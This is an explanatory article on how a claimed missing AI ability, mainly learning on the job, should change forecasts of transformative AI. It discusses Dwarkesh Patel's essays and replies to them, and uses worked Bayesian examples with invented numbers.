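# How identified capability bottlenecks change forecasts of transformative AI

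## What a capability bottleneck is and what a timeline forecast says

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who forecast its arrival usually start from what AI systems can and cannot do now. Some also identify a capability bottleneck, a single missing ability that they think holds up the rest. Candidates have included operating a computer reliably through a week-long task and learning on the job as a new employee does.

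Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that the main obstacle was AI models' inability to learn on the job. He concluded that large change would come later than some of his guests thought but would be bigger when it came. Seventeen months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he expected superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030, although he still did not think that models could learn on the job.

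### Forecasts as distributions

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone. When people quote a single year from it, they usually mean the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have happened. The invented forecast below, made at the start of 2027, shows what a single year leaves out.

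| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| 2029 | 14% | 44% | 20% |
| 2030 | 7% | 51% | 12.5% |
| 2031 | 4% | 55% | 8% |
| Later or never | 45% | | |

The median is 2030, the year the third column passes 50 percent, but the most likely single year is 2028. Readers mix the two up. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of superhuman AI. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

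The last column gives the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. At the start of 2027, the chance that the milestone arrives in 2030 is 7 percent. If it has not arrived by January 2030, the 44 percent chance assigned to earlier years no longer applies, so the chance for 2030 becomes 7 out of the remaining 56, or 12.5 percent.

In this table, the hazard rate falls after 2028. Patel's 2025 essay gave a reason to expect a similar decline. Companies had been increasing the computing power used to train their leading models more than fourfold a year, and Patel thought that chips, electricity and money could not sustain that pace beyond 2030. If the milestone had not been reached by then, the chance of reaching it in each later year would be smaller.

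A real forecast has the same shape. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a research group that revises its forecasts every few months, put the probability that coding would be automated at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. These figures imply an average hazard rate of about 24 percent a year up to 2030 and about 13 percent a year over the next five years. He and his colleagues have since moved their dates much closer. Such distributions have a long right tail, so news that pushes a forecast later can also make the forecaster less certain of the date. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that when timelines lengthen, the remaining probability spreads over more years.

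Some published medians also assume that the forecast event will happen. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel whether most of its members would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert put the probability at 80 percent. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80 percent gives overall probabilities of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These results are approximate because each figure is a median over different people, but they imply that the overall probability reaches 50 percent some years after 2050.

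### Which milestone

Forecasters predict dates for different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several that people conflate, including the first AI system with a particular ability, the first large effect in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

Four milestones matter most for arguments about bottlenecks. The narrowest is the automation of coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as a system that reaches the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second is the automation of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the term Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) for the stage at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers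 alone than on the best human team without AI. The third, from the same update, is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would let it do all white-collar work. The fourth is transformative AI, which depends on what happens in the economy as well as on what a system can do in a laboratory.

Definitions of the white-collar milestone differ in ways that could move a forecast date by years. For the Forecasting Research Institute panel, AGI had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it also had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The AI Futures Project's definition sets no limit on running costs. Since August 2026, the project's forecasts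 have also assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, compared well-known forecasters under one shared definition of AGI but conceded that it fit some of them only loosely.

One person can therefore give different dates for different milestones without being inconsistent. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees about a 20 percent chance of an explosion of AI progress before 2029 that yields systems more competent than any human expert, while his median date for full automation is 2040. Lambert (2026) separates the milestones more sharply in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at engineering the large computer systems on which companies train AI, but does not expect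 this to make the models dramatically different in nature.

An AI system that lacks one ability can miss one of these milestones and still reach another. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Patel said that OpenAI's GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics, but could not be his video editor. An editor has to learn one employer's taste over months, and nobody can write that taste down as a test. Patel thinks AI research is closer to mathematics, because researchers can check much of it against numbers, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If he is right, a system that cannot learn the way an editor does might still automate AI research. Cindy Wu, a critic, replied that finding measures a model cannot game is most of the work.

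### The vocabulary of learning

A language model such as GPT-6 is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use.

The model can still adapt to material in its current input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described writing an article with a model whose first suggestions were poor. After he rewrote a passage and showed the model the result, its suggestions for the next passage improved, but the improvement was gone at the end of the session.

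In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It suits tasks with a clear score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. Companies mostly do it before they release a model, using tasks they have prepared.

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use, without losing earlier skills. Training a model on new material can overwrite what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to the paper *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a system should not only avoid forgetting but also stay able to learn new things, relearn old ones quickly, and do so with little memory or computation. The definition allows the improvement to be stored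 in changed weights or in notes that the system writes for itself and reads later, provided that the notes make it better at the work and keep doing so.

### When a gap is a bottleneck

A capability gap is something people can do that current AI systems do badly or not at all. A gap is a bottleneck for a given milestone if the milestone requires the missing ability and AI systems are likely to acquire it last, or nearly last, among the required abilities. Current systems have many gaps, and most of them are not bottlenecks.

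The second condition is easier to forget. If a milestone requires three abilities that arrive in 2027, 2028 and 2032, it comes in 2032. If the second ability arrived a year earlier, that date wouldn't change, but a one-year delay to the third would move it to 2033. Anyone who calls an ability a bottleneck is therefore also making a forecast about all the others. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Patel on this point in a reply to his 2025 essay. He accepted that learning on the job was very useful, but thought that something else was holding models back on most useful tasks at the time. In software engineering, they still fell short of what a person could do in three hours, which he thought was because they were poor at acting independently or simply confused.

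Physical limits and adoption barriers can also delay a milestone, but they are not capability gaps. A physical limit, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, takes construction and money to relieve. An adoption barrier exists when the AI can do the work but organisations are slow to use it because of habit, law, cost or distrust. Patel's essay opens by distinguishing adoption barriers from capability gaps. He argues that large companies had failed to transform themselves with AI because it was hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of the models at all, not because their managers were "too stodgy".

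An obstacle is, roughly, a capability gap if AI systems still could not do the job when every firm wanted to use them and had all the chips it could run. Different obstacles also delay different milestones. Reluctant customers can delay change across the whole economy, but they would barely delay the SAR milestone, which an AI company could reach by using its own system internally. In practice, the categories overlap. Greenblatt noted that learning efficiently from experience might need a great deal of computation, in which case discovering a method would replace a capability gap with a physical limit.

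Mathematics is a difficult case for the first condition. Patel's November 2026 essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who saw very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry. Patel agreed but pointed out that the systems had still solved a Millennium Prize problem. They had other strengths, chiefly persistence and a superhuman capacity to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Using other abilities to reach a milestone without closing the gap is a workaround. The inability to ask deep questions was therefore a real gap but not a bottleneck for solving well-posed problems. It may well be a bottleneck for a milestone such as founding a new branch of mathematics.

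Arithmetic meets the first condition but not the second. Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. A system that cannot add reliably, and has no tool to do it instead, will not automate engineering or accounting, so the ability was necessary. But the gap closed early, while models still lacked much else, and the milestones did not arrive at that point. An observer who called arithmetic the bottleneck in 2023 would have been wrong about the order in which the gaps would close.

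Reliability is harder to classify because it comes in degrees. If a job has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99 percent of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, it finishes the job without error about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, the figure is about 90 percent. The more reliable system has no ability that the other lacks, yet an employer might be willing to use only the more reliable one.

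Forecasters have tried to quantify this using a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR records how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate drops below a chosen level. At an 80 percent success rate, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model managed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasters have to judge how long the tasks would need to be for a model to count as an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo had set this threshold at three years, but in April 2026 he cut it to one year because a new model had impressed him, he and colleagues reported. His median estimate in the same update was that task length doubles every four months. At that rate, the change of threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, the AI Futures Project said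 it was unclear whether any finite task length would correspond to the milestone.

Reliability can count as a bottleneck only once someone has said how much of it the milestone requires, and the same is true of continual learning. Greenblatt thought that models differed from people in continual learning more in degree than in kind. In his view, they were worse at judging whether they had done something well, and they learned less from each experience. Patel set a high threshold, an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person, and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2032. A company that wanted only a somewhat better assistant each month would probably have a shorter wait.

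### Two claims

People who argue from a bottleneck usually make two claims at once. The delay claim is that the bottleneck makes the milestone less likely in the next few years. In the invented table, it moves probability from 2027 and 2028 to later years or to never. The size claim is that the bottleneck makes the eventual effect of AI larger than expected. The table contains only dates, so it is not evidence for or against this claim. A forecaster could accept the delay and still think the last ability will add no more than the earlier ones did, or could expect an enormous effect and see no reason for delay. The delay claim therefore needs evidence about how soon the gap will close and whether the milestone has to wait for it, while the size claim needs evidence about what AI systems could do with the missing ability that they can't do now.

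## The argument that a missing ability means later but larger change

In his June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel argued that a missing ability would delay transformative change but make it larger. He wrote the essay after interviewing guests on the Dwarkesh Podcast who put AGI anywhere from two to twenty years away. He began his argument with what makes an employee useful.

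### People improve at a job and models do not

Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, more than because of their raw intelligence. He bases this on more than a hundred hours spent building small tools with language models to help produce his podcast. The models rewrote automatic transcripts for readability, picked out clips to post online and helped him write essays. He rated them five out of ten, although these jobs were short, self-contained and involved only text, and so should have suited them. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing what excited him and what the audience liked. The models did not improve in this way, so he still paid a person to do the work.

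Patel used learning the saxophone to explain why instructions could not replace learning through practice. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In his example, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Patel thought no notes, however refined, would produce a saxophonist. Someone who uses a language model is in the teacher's position, because each new session starts with the same model and the user can improve only the notes.

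The example is persuasive because much of playing an instrument is hard to put into words. It is less clear how much office work is like that. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a model can take in far longer notes than any student, and that a user can restart the model from the same state as often as necessary. He suggested giving the model a curated set of Patel's past edits at the start of each session. The dispute was still open in 2026, when *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from 80,000 Hours, listed the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

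Some products already carried information forward when Patel wrote. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, condensed a long session into a summary and continued from there. Patel found that it often then undid an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even less well outside software engineering, because less of the work in other fields consists of text. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained that assistants that seem to remember a user keep notes in a separate database, and their weights stay the same.

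Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but somebody has to build the practice tasks and the scoring. Patel's editors had not needed a specially built exercise for each part of their job. He could imagine a smarter model turning a user's comments into practice problems for itself, but he thought this sounded very hard and didn't know how well it would work across different kinds of task. Greenblatt thought that Patel's own podcast tasks needed much less, and that ordinary further training with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, though companies hadn't made this easy for customers to do.

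### No obvious method, so most jobs stay with people

Patel could see no obvious way to add continuous learning to the kind of model companies were building, and found it hard to imagine a solution within a few years. According to Transformer, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever sided with Patel several months later, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, but by late November Patel did not think one had arrived.

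Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the inference. He also had long timelines, but he wrote in a reply collected by Mowshowitz that such limitations hold until somebody finds a trick that removes them. He gave the example of using reinforcement learning to train models to reason in steps. If he is right, the lack of an obvious method in 2025 is weak evidence that there will be none in 2027.

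Patel concluded that people would keep doing most white-collar work for the time being. He thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear. He was answering Trenton Bricken, another Anthropic researcher, who had said on the podcast that even then companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel expected companies to automate many tasks this way but few whole jobs, because a system that could not build up context could not work as an employee.

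The 25 percent figure is Patel's judgement about what the models of June 2025 could do if progress stopped, which he did not expect. He offered no calculation for it. The figure assumes that firms would mostly try to fit AI into existing jobs. Mowshowitz thought they would instead rebuild the work around what models could do, and that the effect would be transformational even without continual learning.

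### The two bets

Patel named two achievements and the year by which he would take an even bet on each. He chose 2028 for an AI system that does his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill out the form and send it to the tax authority. Douglas and Bricken had told him to expect something similar by the end of 2026.

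This bet is mainly about computer use, which is a different gap from continual learning. Patel gave several reasons for expecting slow progress:

- A model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job correctly, and processing images of a screen takes more computation than processing text.
- Companies had no store of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet.
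- Simple ideas take a long time to get right. Two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although training a model on problems with checkable answers seems obvious in retrospect.

He compared computer use in 2025 with GPT-2, an early language model, and the tax job with GPT-4, released four years later. More computing power and more researchers might make up for the problem being harder. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on an earlier date, arguing that tax work breaks down into small, common steps that a person or another model can check.

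Published tests cover only parts of the job. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), which appeared a month after Patel's essay, tests the calculation that tax software performs after someone has collected and entered the information. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, is closer to what Patel described. Its researchers wrote 55 fictional individual US tax cases and withheld some facts, so a model had to notice what was missing and ask a simulated taxpayer. Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every key field right, in 64 percent of cases, and Claude Fable 5.1 most often reached the correct final result, in about 82 percent. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) covers research questions about US corporate tax. Its best score was about 78 percent in September, and preparing forms and filings was one of the hardest categories.

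Neither of these 2026 tests requires a model to search a business owner's email or press a slow supplier for an invoice, so the bet is still open. The standard is also a competent person's work, not a perfect return. Mowshowitz recalled that accountants at a prestigious firm once left out his city tax.

Patel chose 2032 for the second bet, on an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His test was whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. He had no particular method in mind, but GPT-1 had come out seven years earlier, and he thought another seven years could well be enough to find one.

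An even chance of a solution between June 2025 and the end of 2032 amounts to a hazard rate of about 9 percent a year, if the rate is constant. That rate gives about a 21 percent chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Patel presumably put the chance lower, since he doubted that a solution would come within a few years. But he described his distributions as very wide and called superintelligence in 2028 plausible enough to prepare for. Kokotajlo, who expected AI to speed up the research, gave learning on the job even odds by the end of 2028.

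### The falling chance after 2030

Patel expected progress to come mostly from better algorithms after about 2030, when computing power could no longer grow as fast. He thought researchers would already have found the easier ones, at least within deep learning, the approach behind today's models, so the yearly chance of AGI would drop steeply. If AI took longer than he forecast, the world might therefore look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

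This is hard to reconcile with the 2032 bet. If the hazard rate for human-like learning is constant until the end of 2030 and then halves, a 50 percent chance by the end of 2032 requires a chance of about 44 percent by the end of 2030. That is high for someone who sees no obvious method. Patel could reply that the bet and the falling hazard rate concern different milestones, but he also wrote that an AI that met the bet's conditions would bring at least a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

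It is also uncertain how much slower growth in computing power would delay this particular ability. If the missing piece is an idea that researchers can test on small models, they could find it in 2033 about as easily as in 2029. If they can recognise a good method only in very large training runs, Patel's expectation of a steep drop is more reasonable.

### Why the change would be larger

Patel expected the value of AI models to jump once they could learn on the job. Copies of a model would work throughout the economy and combine what they learned, so one system would in effect be learning every job at once. He thought such a system might soon function as a superintelligence even without further progress on algorithms. He had already written about the advantages AIs gain from being copied and merged in a January 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site.

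The jump he described is in economic value, and it does not have to happen overnight. In the same June essay, he predicted that competition to ship every advance quickly would lead companies to release a broken early version of continual learning long before they had one that matched people, so he expected plenty of warning.

### What changed in December 2025

Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described himself as moderately bearish in the short term and explosively bullish in the long term. His new argument for delay was based on AI companies paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learned particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that either models would soon learn on the job, which would make this training pointless, or they would not, which would mean AGI was not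 close.

A company that expects a much better learner in three years may still want a model that can use Excel this year, and a training environment for Excel could pay for itself before it became obsolete. Patel considered a related objection, that teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than having every copy learn it again. He accepted this for common tools but replied that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company and its circumstances.

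Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work included examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel argued that it would not be worth building a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task, and that people are valuable because nobody has to build such programmes for them. The argument rests partly on cost. If building a training exercise became cheap enough, companies could cover many of these small tasks without a model that learns as people do.

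Patel also rejected the idea that companies could use their current methods to build an automated AI researcher and leave it to discover better ways of learning. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem. By November 2026, he had largely abandoned this objection.

The December essay is more cautious about the size of the change. Patel now compared continual learning with in-context learning, which had impressed people in GPT-3 and was still being improved. He expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought a human-level version might take another five to ten years. That range is consistent with his 2032 bet, so the delay he expected had hardly changed. But if the ability improves gradually, its value will probably grow gradually too. Competitors would also have time to work out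 and copy each advance, so Patel did not expect the first company with continual learning to gain a large lead.

Patel added that pooled experience might bring diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand would learn less. He doubted that the millionth would often see something important that all the others had missed. He suggested that the gains might follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the number of copies reduces errors by the same proportion. If each increase cut errors by a fifth, halving them would take roughly a thousand times as many copies. Patel did not estimate the real figure, though the benefit of adding copies depends heavily on it.

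Patel's December essay also bears on whether continual learning is a bottleneck at all. In it, he predicted that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but would not have automated all knowledge work because other abilities would turn out to be missing. Overcoming earlier obstacles, such as reasoning, had not brought AGI either. In June he had thought that a system capable of continual learning might quickly become a superintelligence. The two views are compatible if the progress by 2030 is only partial, but the December essay gives less reason to think that continual learning will be the last obstacle.

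Patel also gave a reason, unrelated to pooled experience, to expect a large effect. The best knowledge workers produce a disproportionate share of the value, so comparing a model with the median worker overstates the model's value. A model that matched the best workers could have an explosive effect.

### Accepting one claim without the other

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, accepted the delay but not the unusually large effect. In October 2025 he told Patel that working AI agents were a decade away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, summarised his reason as a lack of sufficient intelligence and context. When Patel asked what the bottlenecks were, Karpathy answered "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, *AI 2027 Six Months Later*, 2025). But in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, he expected AI, like earlier technologies, to continue a decades-long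 trend of accelerating growth.

Kokotajlo's position is nearly the opposite. He expects an enormous effect, and Patel reported in late November 2026 that Kokotajlo also expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel's own view moved closer to Kokotajlo's in 2026.

One claim could also be right and the other wrong for technical reasons. If researchers discovered human-like learning next year, the delay claim would be wrong, but the size claim could still be right, because copies of an AI could pool their experience just as well as if the discovery had taken until 2035. If the discovery instead took until 2040 and produced a method so expensive to run that companies used it for only a few jobs, the delay claim would be right and the size claim wrong.

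A delay could make the effect larger if chips and other AI abilities accumulated in the meantime, which forecasters call an overhang, but Patel did not rely on this in either essay. He claimed that the effect would be larger than people expect if they imagine AGI as more of the current models. Somebody who already expects an intelligence explosion has no reason to expect a bigger one because models cannot yet learn on the job.

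The whole argument needs the following premises, some of which Patel left unstated.

| Premise | Claim that needs it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters have not already allowed for the missing ability | Both, as reasons to change a forecast | Existing forecasts that already include slow progress on learning |
| Other necessary abilities will arrive no later than learning on the job | Both | Other gaps that still block the milestone after this one closes |
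| AI cannot reach the milestone without learning as people do | Delay | Systems that do the work with notes, frequent retraining or cheap training for each task |
| A gap with no obvious solution usually lasts for years | Delay | A record of similar gaps closing soon after people named them |
| AI will not greatly speed up the search for a solution | Delay | AI systems that do much of AI research before they can learn on the job |
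| Copies can pool what they learn, cheaply and without steep diminishing returns | Size | High computing costs, or little gain from additional copies |

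## How far one named bottleneck should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 at 48 percent, then finds good evidence that it requires AI systems that can learn on the job. The forecast should fall by an amount that depends on how likely the forecaster already thought this requirement was, how strong the evidence is, and how long the requirement would delay transformative AI. Probability theory gives a rule for combining these judgements but not the judgements themselves, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

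### Revising the dates

At first, the forecaster sees a 30 percent chance that the milestone requires human-like learning on the job. The chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030 is only 20 percent if such learning is required, because researchers must first find a method for it, and 60 percent if it is not. Weighting these two chances by how likely each case is gives a forecast of 48 percent (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 60). By the end of 2040, researchers will have had much more time to find a method, so the two chances are 75 and 85 percent and the forecast is 82 percent.

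Several companies now run a year-long trial in which AI agents work beside new hires and are allowed to keep any notes. The new hires keep improving, while the agents stop improving after a few weeks. This result would be surprising if notes were a good enough workaround. The forecaster gives the result a probability of 0.8 if the milestone requires the ability and 0.2 if it does not.

The rule for using such a result comes from Thomas Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763). The essay shows that the probability of two events both happening is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second if the first happens. If someone learns that the second event has happened, the probability that the first has happened too is therefore the probability of both divided by the probability of the second.

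Here the first "event" is that the milestone requires the ability, and the second is the disappointing trial. The probability of both is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. The trial could also disappoint although the milestone does not require the ability, with probability 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. So:

Probability that the milestone requires the ability, given the trial = 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63

The calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds. The forecaster began with odds of 3 to 7. The result was four times as likely in one case as in the other, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the starting odds by 4 gives 12 to 7, or 63 percent, as before.

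With the new weights, the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030 falls from 48 to 35 percent, but the chance by the end of 2040 falls only from 82 to 79 percent. Of the 13 percentage points removed from the period up to 2030, about ten move to the following decade and three to later years or never. If the probability within that decade is spread evenly, the median moves from mid-2031 to mid-2034. A headline saying the forecast had slipped by three years would be accurate, but readers could easily miss that the chance by 2040 had hardly changed.

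The forecast for any date falls by the rise in the probability that the ability is necessary, here 33 percentage points, multiplied by the difference that the requirement makes to that date. That difference is 40 points for 2030 and 10 points for 2040. Even someone certain that the milestone required the ability would not put the 2030 figure below 20 percent. Someone who thought before the trial that the ability was 90 percent likely to be necessary would move to 97 percent after it, which would lower their 2030 forecast by only about three points. Patel's argument was most useful to people who had not yet thought much about the missing ability.

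An essay that names a bottleneck is usually weaker evidence than a trial. In June 2025 forecasters already knew that models forgot what they had learned when a session ended, so this fact alone gave them no reason to revise their forecasts. They could learn from Patel's reasons for thinking it mattered, and from his hundred hours of trying to get round it. If an essay of that quality is one and a half times as likely to appear when the ability is necessary as when it isn't, the 2030 forecast falls from 48 to 44 percent. A second essay based on the same observations should barely change the forecast.

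The example assumes that the trial provides evidence only about whether the milestone requires the ability. A year of failed attempts might also suggest that the problem is harder than it looked. The forecaster would then have to lower the 20 percent as well, using evidence about how long comparable gaps have lasted.

Greenblatt made a similar revision in August 2025, although he did not base it on a named gap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to 15 percent, but his probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50 to 45 percent. At the beginning of the year he had thought very fast progress quite plausible, perhaps enough for models to succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. By August, progress had been somewhat faster than the historical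 rate, but without a large jump. He concluded that full automation before 2028 would probably need a breakthrough, while 2033 still left time for steady improvement.

### Adding the size of the effect

The size claim needs one more pair of numbers. Let the effect of transformative AI be 1 if the milestone does not require learning on the job and 3 if it does. The units are arbitrary, and the effect is zero if the milestone has not arrived. Before the trial, the expected effect by 2040 is:

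0.3 × 0.75 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.85 × 1 = 1.27

After the trial, with 0.63 in place of 0.3, the expected effect is 1.73. It has risen by more than a third even though the milestone has become slightly less likely by 2040, as Patel described.

Nearly all of this comes from assuming an effect of 3 in the second case. The trial shifts weight from a case worth 0.85 (an 85 percent chance of an effect of 1) to a case worth 0.75 times the assumed effect. The expected effect therefore rises only if the assumed effect exceeds 0.85 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.13. If it is 1, the expected effect falls from 0.82 to 0.79, the same as the probability of arrival. Watching agents fail to improve at their jobs gives no information about the right number to assume. A forecaster needs other evidence for that, such as what copies of an AI could do by pooling their experience.

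The threshold is higher for earlier dates. The requirement cuts the chance of arrival by 2030 from 60 to 20 percent, so the effect would have to be more than three times as large to raise the expected effect by that date. At exactly three times, the trial leaves the expected effect at 0.6. People who mainly care about the next few years could accept Patel's whole argument and still have no reason to expect more from AI in that period.

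"Larger when it comes" can also mean the average effect in only those cases where the milestone arrives by 2040. That average rises from 1.55 to 2.20 in the example, and it rises whenever the second number is above 1. If the second number were 1.1, the average would still rise, but the expected effect by 2040 would fall a little because the lower chance of arrival would outweigh the larger effect.

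### If the trial had gone the other way

Before the trial, the forecaster thought there was a 38 percent chance that the agents would stop improving and a 62 percent chance that they would not. If they had kept improving, the probability that the milestone requires human-like learning would have fallen to about 10 percent, and the 2030 forecast would have risen to 56 percent. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.38 × 35 + 0.62 × 56 = 48 percent, which equals the original forecast.

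| What the forecaster learns | Chance that the milestone requires the ability | Milestone by end of 2030 | Milestone by end of 2040 | Expected effect by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 30% | 48% | 82% | 1.27 |
| The agents keep improving | 10% | 56% | 84% | 0.99 |
| A good essay argues for the bottleneck | 39% | 44% | 81% | 1.40 |
| The agents stop improving | 63% | 35% | 79% | 1.73 |
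| The milestone certainly requires the ability | 100% | 20% | 75% | 2.25 |

The equality holds for every column. Eliezer Yudkowsky called it conservation of expected evidence in a 2007 essay of that name. The average of the probabilities a person might hold after looking at the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the probability they hold now. Otherwise, they would already have a reason to change their mind and should do so before looking.

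Yudkowsky's example is the priest Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a virtuous life as proof, since witches were known to pretend. Arguments about bottlenecks can go wrong in the same way. A believer in the bottleneck may count an agent's failure at a long job as confirmation, but dismiss another agent's success by saying that the job can't have needed much learning. Anyone who would have explained away a success has no grounds to revise the forecast after a failure. It helps to write down beforehand which jobs would count as evidence.

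The rule also applies to predictable bad news. Researchers will certainly publish more accounts of what AI systems cannot do. A forecaster who expects to find next year's accounts persuasive, and to lengthen their timeline each time, should lengthen it now.

The two possible revisions can differ in size. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. His computer model gave a chance of under 4 percent that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues then inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and they moved their forecasts to 2027. If Kokotajlo would have gone from 50 to 90 percent on seeing such a speed-up, and the chance of seeing it was 4 percent, then not seeing it should have lowered his forecast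 to about 48 percent. Most quarters without a surprise would have justified lengthening timelines only slightly.

There were reasons to treat the surprise with some caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders had to judge it from METR's conclusions. A result that a model gave less than a 4 percent chance is also evidence that the model is wrong, and Lifland and colleagues used part of their update to look for the error. But their previous forecast also depended on that model, so the possible error was hardly a reason to keep that forecast.

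Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the same principle into a test of whether people change their minds too much. They measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, and uncertainty as the probability times one minus itself, which is largest at 50 percent. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the trial example, both are about 0.011.

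The economists applied the test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20 percent more than their gain in certainty justified. Neglecting the starting probability is one error that produces this pattern. A forecaster who made this error after the trial would look only at the 0.8 and the 0.2, conclude that there is an 80 percent chance the milestone requires the ability, and cut the 2030 forecast to 28 percent instead of 35 percent. A vivid story about a saxophone student probably makes the error more likely. But the geopolitical questions had clear answers within a few years, and forecasters of transformative AI may err differently.

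The test needs probabilities for a fixed event, such as the milestone arriving by 2030. Augenblick and Rabin proved that almost any sequence of revisions to an expected value can be reasonable if nobody knows how uncertain the forecaster was. Published median years have much the same problem, because a median can swing from 2028 to 2031 and back with very little change in the underlying probabilities if the distribution is wide enough.

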